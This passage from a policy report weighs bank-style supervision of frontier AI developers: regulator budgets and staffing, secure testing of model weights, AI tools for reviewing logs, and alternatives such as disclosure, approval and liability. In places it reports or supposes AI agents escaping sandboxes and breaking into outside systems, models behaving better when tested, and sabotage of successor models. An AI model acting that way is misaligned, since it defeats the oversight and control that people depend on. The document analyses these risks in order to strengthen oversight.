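| EU AI Office | More than 140, including 71 in its compliance and safety units | €46.5 million in initial funding | 14 |
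| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | 20 |
| US CAISI | Enough money for about 33 technical staff | About $15 million a year | 7 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | About $950 million a year | 52 per plant |
| OCC | About 3,500 | About $1.2 billion a year | 3 or 4 per bank |

The averages for the older regulators are only a rough guide. The NRC's staff also license new reactors and radioactive materials, and the OCC's average covers both giant banks with permanent teams of examiners and small banks that examiners visit every year or so. The Federal Reserve's supervision of its eight largest banks is a better comparison for frontier developers. Each of those banks had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people in 2014.

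The EU's AI Office is the largest AI body with real legal powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts its safety unit at more than 40 people, though Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 in July for what seems to be the same unit. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the compliance and safety units in 2027, bringing their combined staff to about 111. That is still well short of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, according to Christoph. The office also has more than five companies to watch; it has sent questions about copyright alone to over 30.

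Britain has plenty of expertise but no power to examine a company that refuses. The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and many of its staff came from leading AI companies and universities. DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

CAISI is weaker on both counts. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its funding at $15 million, counting a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. CAISI's present role rests on a 2025 announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and Congress has not yet passed a statute for it. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the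 US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) called it "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A supervisor in that position would struggle to show that it had reached its findings independently.

The two state bodies have a firmer legal basis, but nobody can yet judge their capacity. New York's office can borrow experienced examiners from the Department of Financial Services, but probably few people who have trained a large model. California's Office of Emergency Services knows how to run an emergency line around the clock, which is useful for incident reports, but judging whether Calder's monitor works takes a different skill. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 specifies how many staff this work should have.

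### An estimate for five developers

Suppose a government wanted to supervise five frontier developers as closely as the Federal Reserve supervised its largest banks. The annual cost would be roughly:

annual cost = staff cost × 1.1 × 1.1 + computing + secure facilities

The first 1.1 adds 10 per cent for general overhead, and the second adds 10 per cent for contracted work. Both percentages come from IFP's cost model for CAISI.

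| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 5 |
| Dedicated staff per developer | 15 | 20 |
| Shared technical specialists | 25 | 45 |
| Support staff | 10 | 24 |
| Total staff | 110 | 169 |
| Yearly cost of each technical employee | $350,000 | $550,000 |
| Yearly cost of each support employee | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Staff cost | $38.5 million | $88.2 million |
| Computing | $3.4 million | $20 million |
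| Secure facilities | $5 million | $20 million |
| **Annual cost** | **$55 million** | **$147 million** |

The higher figure for specialists is based on the New York Fed, which in 2014 added an average of nine to the team for each large firm. The lower figure is based on adding five. IFP suggests one support employee for every six to ten technical employees.

The $350,000 figure also comes from IFP, which multiplied a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025, by about 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and equipment. The high case doubles the salary and keeps the other costs the same.

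The low case uses IFP's allowance for computing, which is 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs. The high case allows for ten investigations a year at each developer, each using as much computing as METR's $400,000 investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The low case would pay for eight such investigations in total. The amounts for secure facilities are guesses, because the cost depends on whether the supervisor can borrow space from another agency.

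Changing one assumption at a time in the low case shows which ones matter most:

| Change to the low case | Added cost per year |
|---|---|
| Ten developers instead of five, with the same shared specialists | $37 million |
| Technical staff cost $550,000 each | $26 million |
| Computing costs $20 million | $17 million |
| Secure facilities cost $20 million | $15 million |
| Teams of 20 instead of 15 | $12 million |
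| 45 shared specialists instead of 25 | $10 million |

The supervisor's budget depends most on the number of developers it covers, so a legislature that lowers a compute threshold is also making a budget decision. Staff pay has the second-largest effect, ahead of team size.

The low estimate is more than three times CAISI's current budget. The range is $11 million to $29 million per developer, compared with the roughly $18 million the NRC spends per plant. Other estimates of the total also fall inside the range. IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need $84 million, and FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, sponsor of a bill to put the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because CAISI also writes standards and studies foreign models, which the estimate here leaves out. It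 also leaves out the supervision of deployers and the lawyers the agency would need if a developer took it to court.

### Pay and hiring

The salary in the low case would attract few people who could work at a frontier developer. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the AI Office was advertising posts at $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Even the doubled salary in the high case, about $390,000, is far below that.

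The AI Office had trouble hiring for reasons besides pay. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It had about 250 staff by August 2025, and at least two members of the AI Office had left to join it. This freedom in hiring seems to have helped, though the institute also started with more than twice as much money as the office.

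Congress has let American bank regulators set their own pay scales since 1989, and an AI supervisor would need a similar exemption. A popular alternative is to copy the special hiring rules Congress created for its semiconductor subsidy programme, which make hiring faster but do not close the pay gap with industry (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Khan also expects a credible evaluator to need people who have worked at frontier developers.

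Not everyone on a team of 15 has to be such a specialist. Calder's examiners compared a researcher's dates with the training records and found that the company had tested an older version of its model. A good bank examiner could have done that. Writing 300 harmful actions that were new to the monitor took more specialised knowledge. A supervisor could pay a few dozen specialists very well, share them among the teams, and fill many of the other posts with experienced examiners from banking, aviation or nuclear power.

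The number of specialists a supervisor needs also depends on the kind of law it enforces. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, because detailed rules for frontier AI would soon be out of date. Principles cost more to enforce, because officials have to judge whether each company's practices are adequate. The paper therefore calls on governments to build up their regulators urgently. If a legislature passes broad principles but doesn't fund the staff to apply them, companies are left to interpret the law themselves.

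### Clearances and contracted evaluators

Some tests of whether a model could help build a weapon draw on classified information, so the people who run them need security clearances. Getting a clearance can take many months and usually requires citizenship, which rules out a large part of the AI workforce. Khan adds that other agencies do not yet have a usable way to pass classified data to CAISI. Most of the work at Calder would not require a clearance, so a supervisor could let new staff start on internal monitoring and test records while they wait, and keep a smaller cleared group for questions about weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

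Contractors can fill some gaps sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The EU can also draw on its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

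Khan doubts that the United States needs an industry of certified private assessors. Such systems make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be quicker to set up and harder to capture. She accepts that the volume could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, which would favour a mixture of government and private assessors. In any case, officials need enough expertise of their own to tell careful contractors from careless ones.

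### Charging the developers

The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the OCC charges each bank according to its size. An AI supervisor could also charge the companies it supervises, which would protect it from some of the yearly uncertainty over appropriations. If developers split the cost equally in the high case, each would pay about $29 million. That is 0.15 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 15 per cent for Calder when it earned $200 million. A fee based on revenue or research spending would be fairer and less likely to keep new companies out.

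Fees can make a regulator dependent on its largest payers. Before it failed in 2008, Washington Mutual provided more than a tenth of the income of the Office of Thrift Supervision, and a bank could leave that agency by changing its charter. If five developers funded an AI supervisor, each would provide a fifth of its budget on average. The danger is smaller if the law fixes the fee and developers cannot choose another supervisor. A developer could still threaten to move abroad, but the fee would be a small reason to do so.

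### When the regulator runs out of time

A shortage of staff matters most when a law gives the regulator a deadline. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it lacked the staff or computing power to finish on time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this rule would constrain developers least when the regulator is busiest.

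Suppose the deadline is 30 days and a thorough evaluation takes one team 21 days. If each of five developers releases a model every three months, a new one arrives about every 18 days. A single team would finish about 17 of the 20 models a year, and its backlog would grow until it missed the deadline.

Two teams would have plenty of time on average, but developers often release models close together to keep up with each other. If three submit models on the same Monday, the teams finish two of them on day 21 and the third on day 42. Under OpenAI's proposal, the third model could go on sale on day 30, after only nine days of evaluation. A developer that expected an unfavourable result could also submit its model in a busy week or answer questions slowly.

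If the FDA misses its target date for a new drug, the company still has to wait. In US merger reviews, companies can complete a deal when the initial waiting period ends, unless officials extend it by asking for more information. Khan suggests a similar, time-limited extension for AI models. In the example, 14 extra days would be enough. The review period should also pause while evaluators wait for an answer from the developer.

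An agency that can always take two more weeks may stop trying to finish on time. Each extension could require a senior official's written approval, and the agency could publish how many it used. Hiring more staff would still be better than relying on extensions. A third team of ten specialists would cost about $4.5 million a year at IFP's rates, which is little compared with what a two-week delay would cost a large developer.

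The current American arrangement is voluntary and does not guarantee a review. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, under a June 2026 executive order, participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the evaluators have enough time.

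All these deadlines concern release. Calder's engineers were using their coding agent before any customer could, so a supervisor with staff only for pre-release tests would have missed this internal use.

### Testing a model without copying it

Some tests require access to a model's weights, for example when specialists examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Doing this work on the developer's premises is safer, because keeping a copy of the weights at the supervisor's offices would give thieves another place to steal them from.

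At Calder, examiners could work in a locked room on computers with no internet connection. They would bring their own test programs, run them on Calder's hardware, and take away only the results. Calder's model has 300 billion parameters, so at two bytes each the weights fill about 600 gigabytes. The results of several hundred tests are mostly text and take up far less. If the room's only outgoing connection were limited to one gigabyte a day, copying the full weights would take about 600 days, and copying a version compressed to a quarter of the size would take about 150.

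The examiners also need to know that Calder has given them the right model. They can run a program that computes a short code from a file of weights. If anything in the file changes, the code changes completely. If the test copy and the copy that engineers use produce the same code, the two files are the same. The examiners would have to run the program on both machines themselves. They would also have to stop Calder from recording their prompts, as the European Commission can already require.

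Classified tests create a conflict over location, because the developer wants to keep its weights in its own building and the government does not want to bring secrets there. The test could run in a government-approved secure room at the developer, or on a classified computer elsewhere that holds the weights only during the test. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI access to classified computing through its own equipment, another agency or a commercial provider. Khan considers such access a prerequisite and a substantial project in itself. This access is one reason the estimate's allowance for facilities varies so much.

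### AI tools for supervisors

Even a team of 20 cannot read everything a developer produces. Tarullo's proposal to have an AI model look for problems in a bank supervisor's data would apply at least as well to AI developers. He grants that the idea may seem fanciful but thinks it may be the "best bet" for fixing supervision and could become essential as banks use more AI.

Financial supervisors have begun to use such tools, mostly for simpler jobs. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) is based on what 42 financial authorities said in early 2025 about their work with generative AI. Thirty-two were at least experimenting with it, but only 12 were using it, and only one had a tool that its supervisors needed to complete a task. The tools in use mainly drafted and edited reports, or summarised and translated documents.

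Some tools in development came closer to Tarullo's idea. One authority was building a system to read the minutes of a bank's board and show whether one director dominated the discussion. Another had developed a tool that reads auditors' lengthy reports on payment companies, grades how well each company complies, and helps supervisors choose which to examine next.

Authorities most often blamed old computer systems, data security and a lack of technical skills for slow progress. When they tried to make the tools part of normal supervision, the main problems were inaccurate answers and staff reluctance to use the tools. Models have improved greatly since the survey, so inaccuracy is probably a smaller problem now. Problems with old computer systems and data security are harder to solve with a better model. The survey recorded what authorities hoped for and noticed, but did not measure whether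 any tool found a problem that people had missed.

The potential saving at an AI developer is large. Calder's pilot produced 30,000 sessions. At half an hour each, reading them would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. Suppose 200 sessions contain a serious fault, and an AI tool detects 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound ones:

flagged sessions = 0.9 × 200 + 0.02 × 29,800 = 180 + 596 = 776

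Fewer than a quarter of the flagged sessions would have a real fault, but an examiner could read all 776 in about ten weeks. The tool would still miss 20 faulty sessions. If those had something in common, such as a new way of hiding a password, the examiners would learn about it only by also reading a random sample of the sessions the tool had passed. They should also test the tool with planted faults, as they tested Calder's monitor.

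Each option for the model that reads the logs has a drawback. One of Calder's own models might share the agent's blind spots, and using a competitor's service would mean sending Calder's confidential logs to a rival. The examiners could keep the logs private by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The best open models are some months behind the leading ones, but they may be good enough for reading logs.

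These tools would help least when supervisors see a problem but are slow to act. A tool could have reminded Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors daily that the bank had changed its stress test, but an official would still have had to decide to respond.

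## Arguments for and against supervising AI developers like banks

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise AI developers, but he sets a demanding test. He thinks governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials wide discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal.

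### The case as five premises

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on Wills by asking why only banking and nuclear power have supervision this intensive. Taken together, the two writers argue as follows:

1. A failure at a frontier developer could do immense harm to people outside the company.
2. Developers know much more about their models than officials do.
3. The technology changes faster than governments can write rules for it.
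4. Companies can prepare for tests and reports that they can predict.
5. Few companies need this oversight, so a government can afford it.

The essay concludes that governments should supervise frontier developers. It warns against relying too heavily on precedent, since nuclear power may be supervised so closely partly because nuclear accidents frighten people. The argument's premises therefore have to hold for AI itself.

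| Premise | Banking | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Bank failures have deepened recessions | Meltdowns have forced mass evacuations | Agents have broken into real companies, but no catastrophe has occurred |
| Firms know more | Examiners can learn most of what bankers know | Engineers understand the physics well | Developers do not fully understand their own models |
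| Change outpaces rules | New products appear within months | Designs last for decades | Some developers release a new leading model every three months |
| Firms can game tests | Many examples | Davis-Besse's owner misled inspectors | Companies can prepare, and models may recognise a test |
| Few firms | 8 banks under the closest supervision | 54 US plants | 3 to 6 US companies |

The essay assumes the stakes are high, while Wills calls the most serious risks speculative for now. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks some have already arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points to the hacking ability of his company's Claude Mythos Preview and expects biological risks to follow soon. He has a commercial reason to describe his own product as powerful, but the break-ins of summer 2026 support his claim about cyberattacks.

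Access would close only part of the knowledge gap. Calder's examiners can learn everything its researchers know about the coding agent, but if the researchers cannot tell whether the agent has recognised a test, the examiners will not find the answer in the files.

Rapid change is a good argument against detailed rules, but it also makes supervision harder, since a full examination can take longer than a model stays in use. The essay's more useful point is that developers concentrate their safety tests around a release, while some of the worst failures could happen between releases, if a model working inside the company sabotages its successor or copies itself to outside computers. This is a reason to monitor continuously, regardless of how fast the technology changes.

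The essay understates the risk of gaming. It notes how much money AI companies could make by gaming the rules, but leaves open whether AI is prone to gaming for other reasons. One such reason is that a model might behave better while it is being examined, whereas a bad loan doesn't change when an examiner opens the file.

The premise that few firms need covering is the weakest for AI. A nuclear plant takes years to build and nobody can download one, but dangerous abilities in AI get cheaper to reproduce. Suppose one first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year. After *t* years:

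compute needed = 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

This gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four, which many more companies could afford. The essay accepts that supervisors might then need a lighter tier for smaller developers. For now, the premise holds for dangers that appear first at the frontier, including those from internal use, but it fails for abilities that have already spread.

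### Objections and replies

#### No agreed measure of safety

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI chiefs of two federal agencies, finds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. New models soon reach the top of each benchmark, nobody reports the uncertainty in test results, and a certificate loses its value once the model changes. Without a reliable way to measure models, an official with wide discretion might end up enforcing a hunch.

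Bank examiners faced the same difficulty for more than a century before regulators set binding capital ratios, but much of their work required no overall measure of safety. They could see, for example, that a loan file had no valuation. Calder's examiners likewise needed no such measure to find that the company had tested the wrong version of its model. This reply answers the objection for faults in a company's procedures, but not for a decision to hold back a model as too dangerous, which requires a judgment about total risk. A regulator that must approve every model would need to make that judgment every time, so the objection is stronger against approval than against supervision.

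#### Uncertain risks and definite costs

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, thinks people exaggerate the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right, supervision would cost money and slow useful products for little benefit. A rough calculation shows which of those costs matters more:

reduction in yearly risk needed to break even = yearly cost of supervision / cost of a catastrophe

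Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. A supervisor with a budget of $147 million, the high estimate for five developers, would pay for itself if it lowered that chance to 0.85 per cent. Suppose the supervisor also delays models, costing companies and their customers $2 billion a year. To pay for itself, it would then have to lower the chance by 2.1 percentage points, which is impossible when the chance is 1 per cent.

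The $100 billion figure is invented, and a catastrophe on the scale of a severe pandemic could cost trillions, which would justify long delays. But the calculation suggests that people who doubt the risks should object much less to monitoring than to a power to hold models back. Wills similarly argues that officials can watch for evidence of speculative risks without restricting anyone in the meantime.

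#### Protection for incumbents

Rules can protect the companies that ask for them. In November 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He used the term in its older sense, in which a regulator shields established firms from competitors. A month earlier he had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, warning that its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

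Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion.

Anthropic's best reply to Sacks's warning is the financial test in the framework it published in June (Anthropic 2026). The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Calder, with $200 million in revenue and $150 million in research spending, would be exempt. If the draft bill keeps such a test, the warning applies only to start-ups that have become very large.

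A financial test does not remove every advantage, however. If every leading company has to wait 90 days, the one in front keeps its lead. Sacks also has an interest, since he co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and start-ups and their investors generally gain from lighter rules. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes founders and venture capitalists in San Francisco as "ebullient" about the White House's approach. Because everybody's motives are mixed, it is more useful to look at how a proposal would affect a new competitor. Under supervision, a new company can usually sell its model while officials watch, but under an approval system it has to wait for permission.

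#### Unclear requirements

Wills concedes that companies may not know how to comply when so much depends on an official's judgment. Calder could meet its own 90 per cent standard, and an official could then tell it that 90 per cent is too low. A small company with two lawyers would find this harder to manage than Google would.

Supervisors can reduce the problem by writing clear findings and answering questions before a launch, but eliminating it would mean giving up the flexibility that makes supervision useful. Written rules are also less certain than they look when the technology is new. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU AI Act, a detailed statute, covers what OpenAI's unreleased model did in July.

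#### Harm that depends on use

Some people want to regulate uses of AI models and leave developers alone, because the harm a model does often depends on its use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues for applying frontier AI laws to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses.

Advocates of regulating uses are right about loan refusals, because examiners like Marlow's can find the problem at the bank. But no deployer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and none would be if Calder's coding agent tampered with Calder's own training code. A deployer also cannot repair a model it only rents. Sector regulators and a developer's supervisor would therefore look for different faults, and neither could replace the other.

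#### Foreign and open-weight developers

American supervisors cannot inspect a laboratory in Beijing, and no supervisor can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Strict oversight at home might push customers towards models that nobody supervises.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests using the supply of advanced chips as leverage by barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing them. He finds that only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making such chips, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This leverage is temporary because China is developing its own chips. Belfield also acknowledges that his plan would make much less sense if better methods let developers use less computing power.

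A more modest reply is that a danger inside an American company remains a danger whatever happens in China. If an unsupervised developer reproduces a hazardous ability several months later, supervision at home will have gained only those months. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an attack, but only if they learned about the ability early. A supervisor with access to internal models could tell them.

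### The alternatives compared

Supervision passes Wills's test only if nothing else would work, so the other proposals need the same scrutiny. Most differ from supervision in what officials can find out and who can stop a dangerous model.

| Approach | What officials learn | Who can stop a dangerous model | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Whatever they ask for, within the law | Officials | Covered |
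| Disclosure with verification | What the law lists, after somebody checks it | Usually a court, if the company broke the law or its own promise | Covered if the law requires reports on it |
| Approval before release | The evidence submitted for each model | Officials, by refusing approval | Covered only if training needs approval too |
| Anthropic's June framework | Company reports and evaluators' reviews | An agency or a court, on listed grounds | Reports cover it, but the remedies mainly concern deployment |
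| Industry-run body | Results of tests before release | The body, once taking part is compulsory | Mostly not covered |
| Licensed private verifiers | Mainly what the verifiers pass on | Nobody directly, though a company can lose its certificate | Depends on the certificate |
| Liability | What emerges in a lawsuit | A court, usually after the harm | Covered only if somebody suffers harm |
| Self-policing | What companies choose to share | The company | Up to the company |

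#### Disclosure and approval

Disclosure requirements cost little and would be hard for officials to abuse. Amodei says Anthropic backed the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody yet knew which safety requirements would be worth imposing. But a company's silence is hard to interpret. LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. A verifier can confirm that a published report is accurate, but a supervisor could call OpenAI and ask about the breach.

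Under approval regulation, a company needs permission before it can sell a product. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how this could work for AI, adapting the FAA's process for certifying aircraft. Calder would first describe its planned model, timetable and security measures, and get permission to train. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and Calder would design an experiment to show that it met each one. If satisfied with the results, the regulator would issue a document stating how Calder could deploy the model and what precautions it had to maintain afterwards.

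*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record as evidence that this approach works. When the paper appeared, US commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010. That count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft, a design the FAA had certified. The plan also depends on a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each, and *Certified Safe* names these among the main obstacles. Another obstacle it names is that companies could use a model internally without permission. A regulator would need something like supervision to catch them.

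#### Anthropic's framework

Amodei also compares AI models to aircraft. He wants a qualified third party to test models before release and a way to block those that fail. The framework Anthropic published alongside his essay limits both to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes any of these worse. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

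The framework gives lawmakers a choice of ways to stop an unsafe model. In one version, an agency could fine a developer or prohibit further releases on any of four grounds:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe.

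An optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA can reach its own conclusion about an aircraft. Suppose Calder were large enough for the framework to cover it, and its evaluator accepted a monitor that catches 61 per cent of harmful actions. The agency could object that the evaluator had only three days, but not that 61 per cent is too low. The safeguard would protect companies from a hostile official, which is a legitimate aim after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would also leave the judgement of risk to the evaluator, and companies might shop for a lenient one. To prevent this, the framework suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

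#### An industry-run body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees brokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to deploy a frontier model in the United States. The White House was reviewing a similar plan that month.

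A self-regulatory body for AI, like FINRA in the securities industry, could probably hire faster and pay better than a government agency. But Google and its competitors would fund the organisation that judges them. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated before the 2008 crisis. It recommends that AI companies fund shared testing equipment but not the work of defining "safe". FINRA also answers to a government agency. A body for AI would need similar oversight, by staff who understand the tests well enough to notice when the body goes easy on a member.

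#### Private verifiers and liability

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. Competing verifiers might adapt faster than a public agency, but developers could again pick the most lenient. The legal protection makes this worse, because a victim could not sue the developer over a risk that the verifier had missed. Anthropic argues in its framework that compliance should not give a company immunity.

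Sacks wants to rely mainly on liability to keep AI developers in check. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wish, but to stop seeking an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that would displace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December, the EU will apply strict product liability to software, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

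Liability lets a company decide for itself how to be safe, and it works well for losses the company can pay for. A catastrophe is different:

expected bill = chance of harm × chance of losing in court × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

If Calder is worth $2 billion and its model causes $100 billion of damage, Calder can pay for at most 2 per cent of it, so its owners have far too little financial reason to prevent it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would address this with compulsory insurance, punitive damages and strict liability for certain harms, according to Bullock (2026). An insurer facing a large claim would want to see Calder's test records and might refuse cover until Calder improved its monitor. This would be private supervision, but the insurer would find the risk as hard to quantify as everyone else does.

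#### Self-policing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page accord. Each company promised "robust internal controls", an external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026).

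Self-policing costs the public little, and the companies have reasons to avoid a disaster that would ruin them. But self-policing doesn't address the case regulation exists for, in which a company gains by skipping precautions and other people bear the risk. Several signatories seem to agree. Two months later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). They may not want the same limits. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside his company.

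### Light monitoring with powers that grow

Many of these ideas can work together. Wills would start with a law that forbids companies from training models above a compute threshold unless they accept supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly collect reports and spread good safety practices among developers. They would delay a model, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence only if they found serious risks. Belfield describes a similar progression, in which developers first have to announce a training run, then assess its risks, and eventually get permission for it.

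Bullock and Christoph Winter call their version "radical optionality". Governments would gather information, protect whistleblowers and hire experts now, and postpone restrictive rules until they know more. Bullock considers this compatible with liability and private verification. He admits that libertarians may see it as giving the government the means to intervene and trusting it not to imagine reasons to do so.

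The difficult part is deciding when to use the stronger powers. American drug regulation is a discouraging precedent. Congress first required companies to submit evidence of safety in 1938, the year after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people. The FDA then had only 60 days to reject a drug, and it took the thalidomide disaster for Congress to extend this to 180 days in 1962. A law could avoid waiting for deaths by specifying in advance which evidence would activate which power. For example:

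| Evidence | Power that begins |
|---|---|
| None needed | Read logs and reports, interview staff and repeat tests |
| A company's agent escapes its controls and enters an outside system | Require a correction before the company uses that model more widely |
| Two independent teams find that a model gives untrained people serious help with a biological weapon | Hold back its release for 30 days, with a quick review by a court |
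| Agents run inside a company for a week without its staff knowing | Require permission for that company's next large training run |

Defining the required evidence would stop officials from tightening control merely because they disliked a company, and from gathering proof indefinitely, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. Each condition would still leave something to argue about, such as what counts as "serious help". A company might also avoid looking for evidence that would bring it under stricter control, so supervisors would need to run some of the tests themselves from the start. The stronger powers should expire after a fixed period unless new evidence justifies them, because an alarming test result may later prove misleading.

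Amodei thinks disclosure alone is no longer enough. He expects that the most powerful systems may eventually need controls closer to those on nuclear materials, but he would not impose them yet. Under the conditions in the table, regulation could also now go beyond monitoring, because OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and entered Hugging Face's systems in July.
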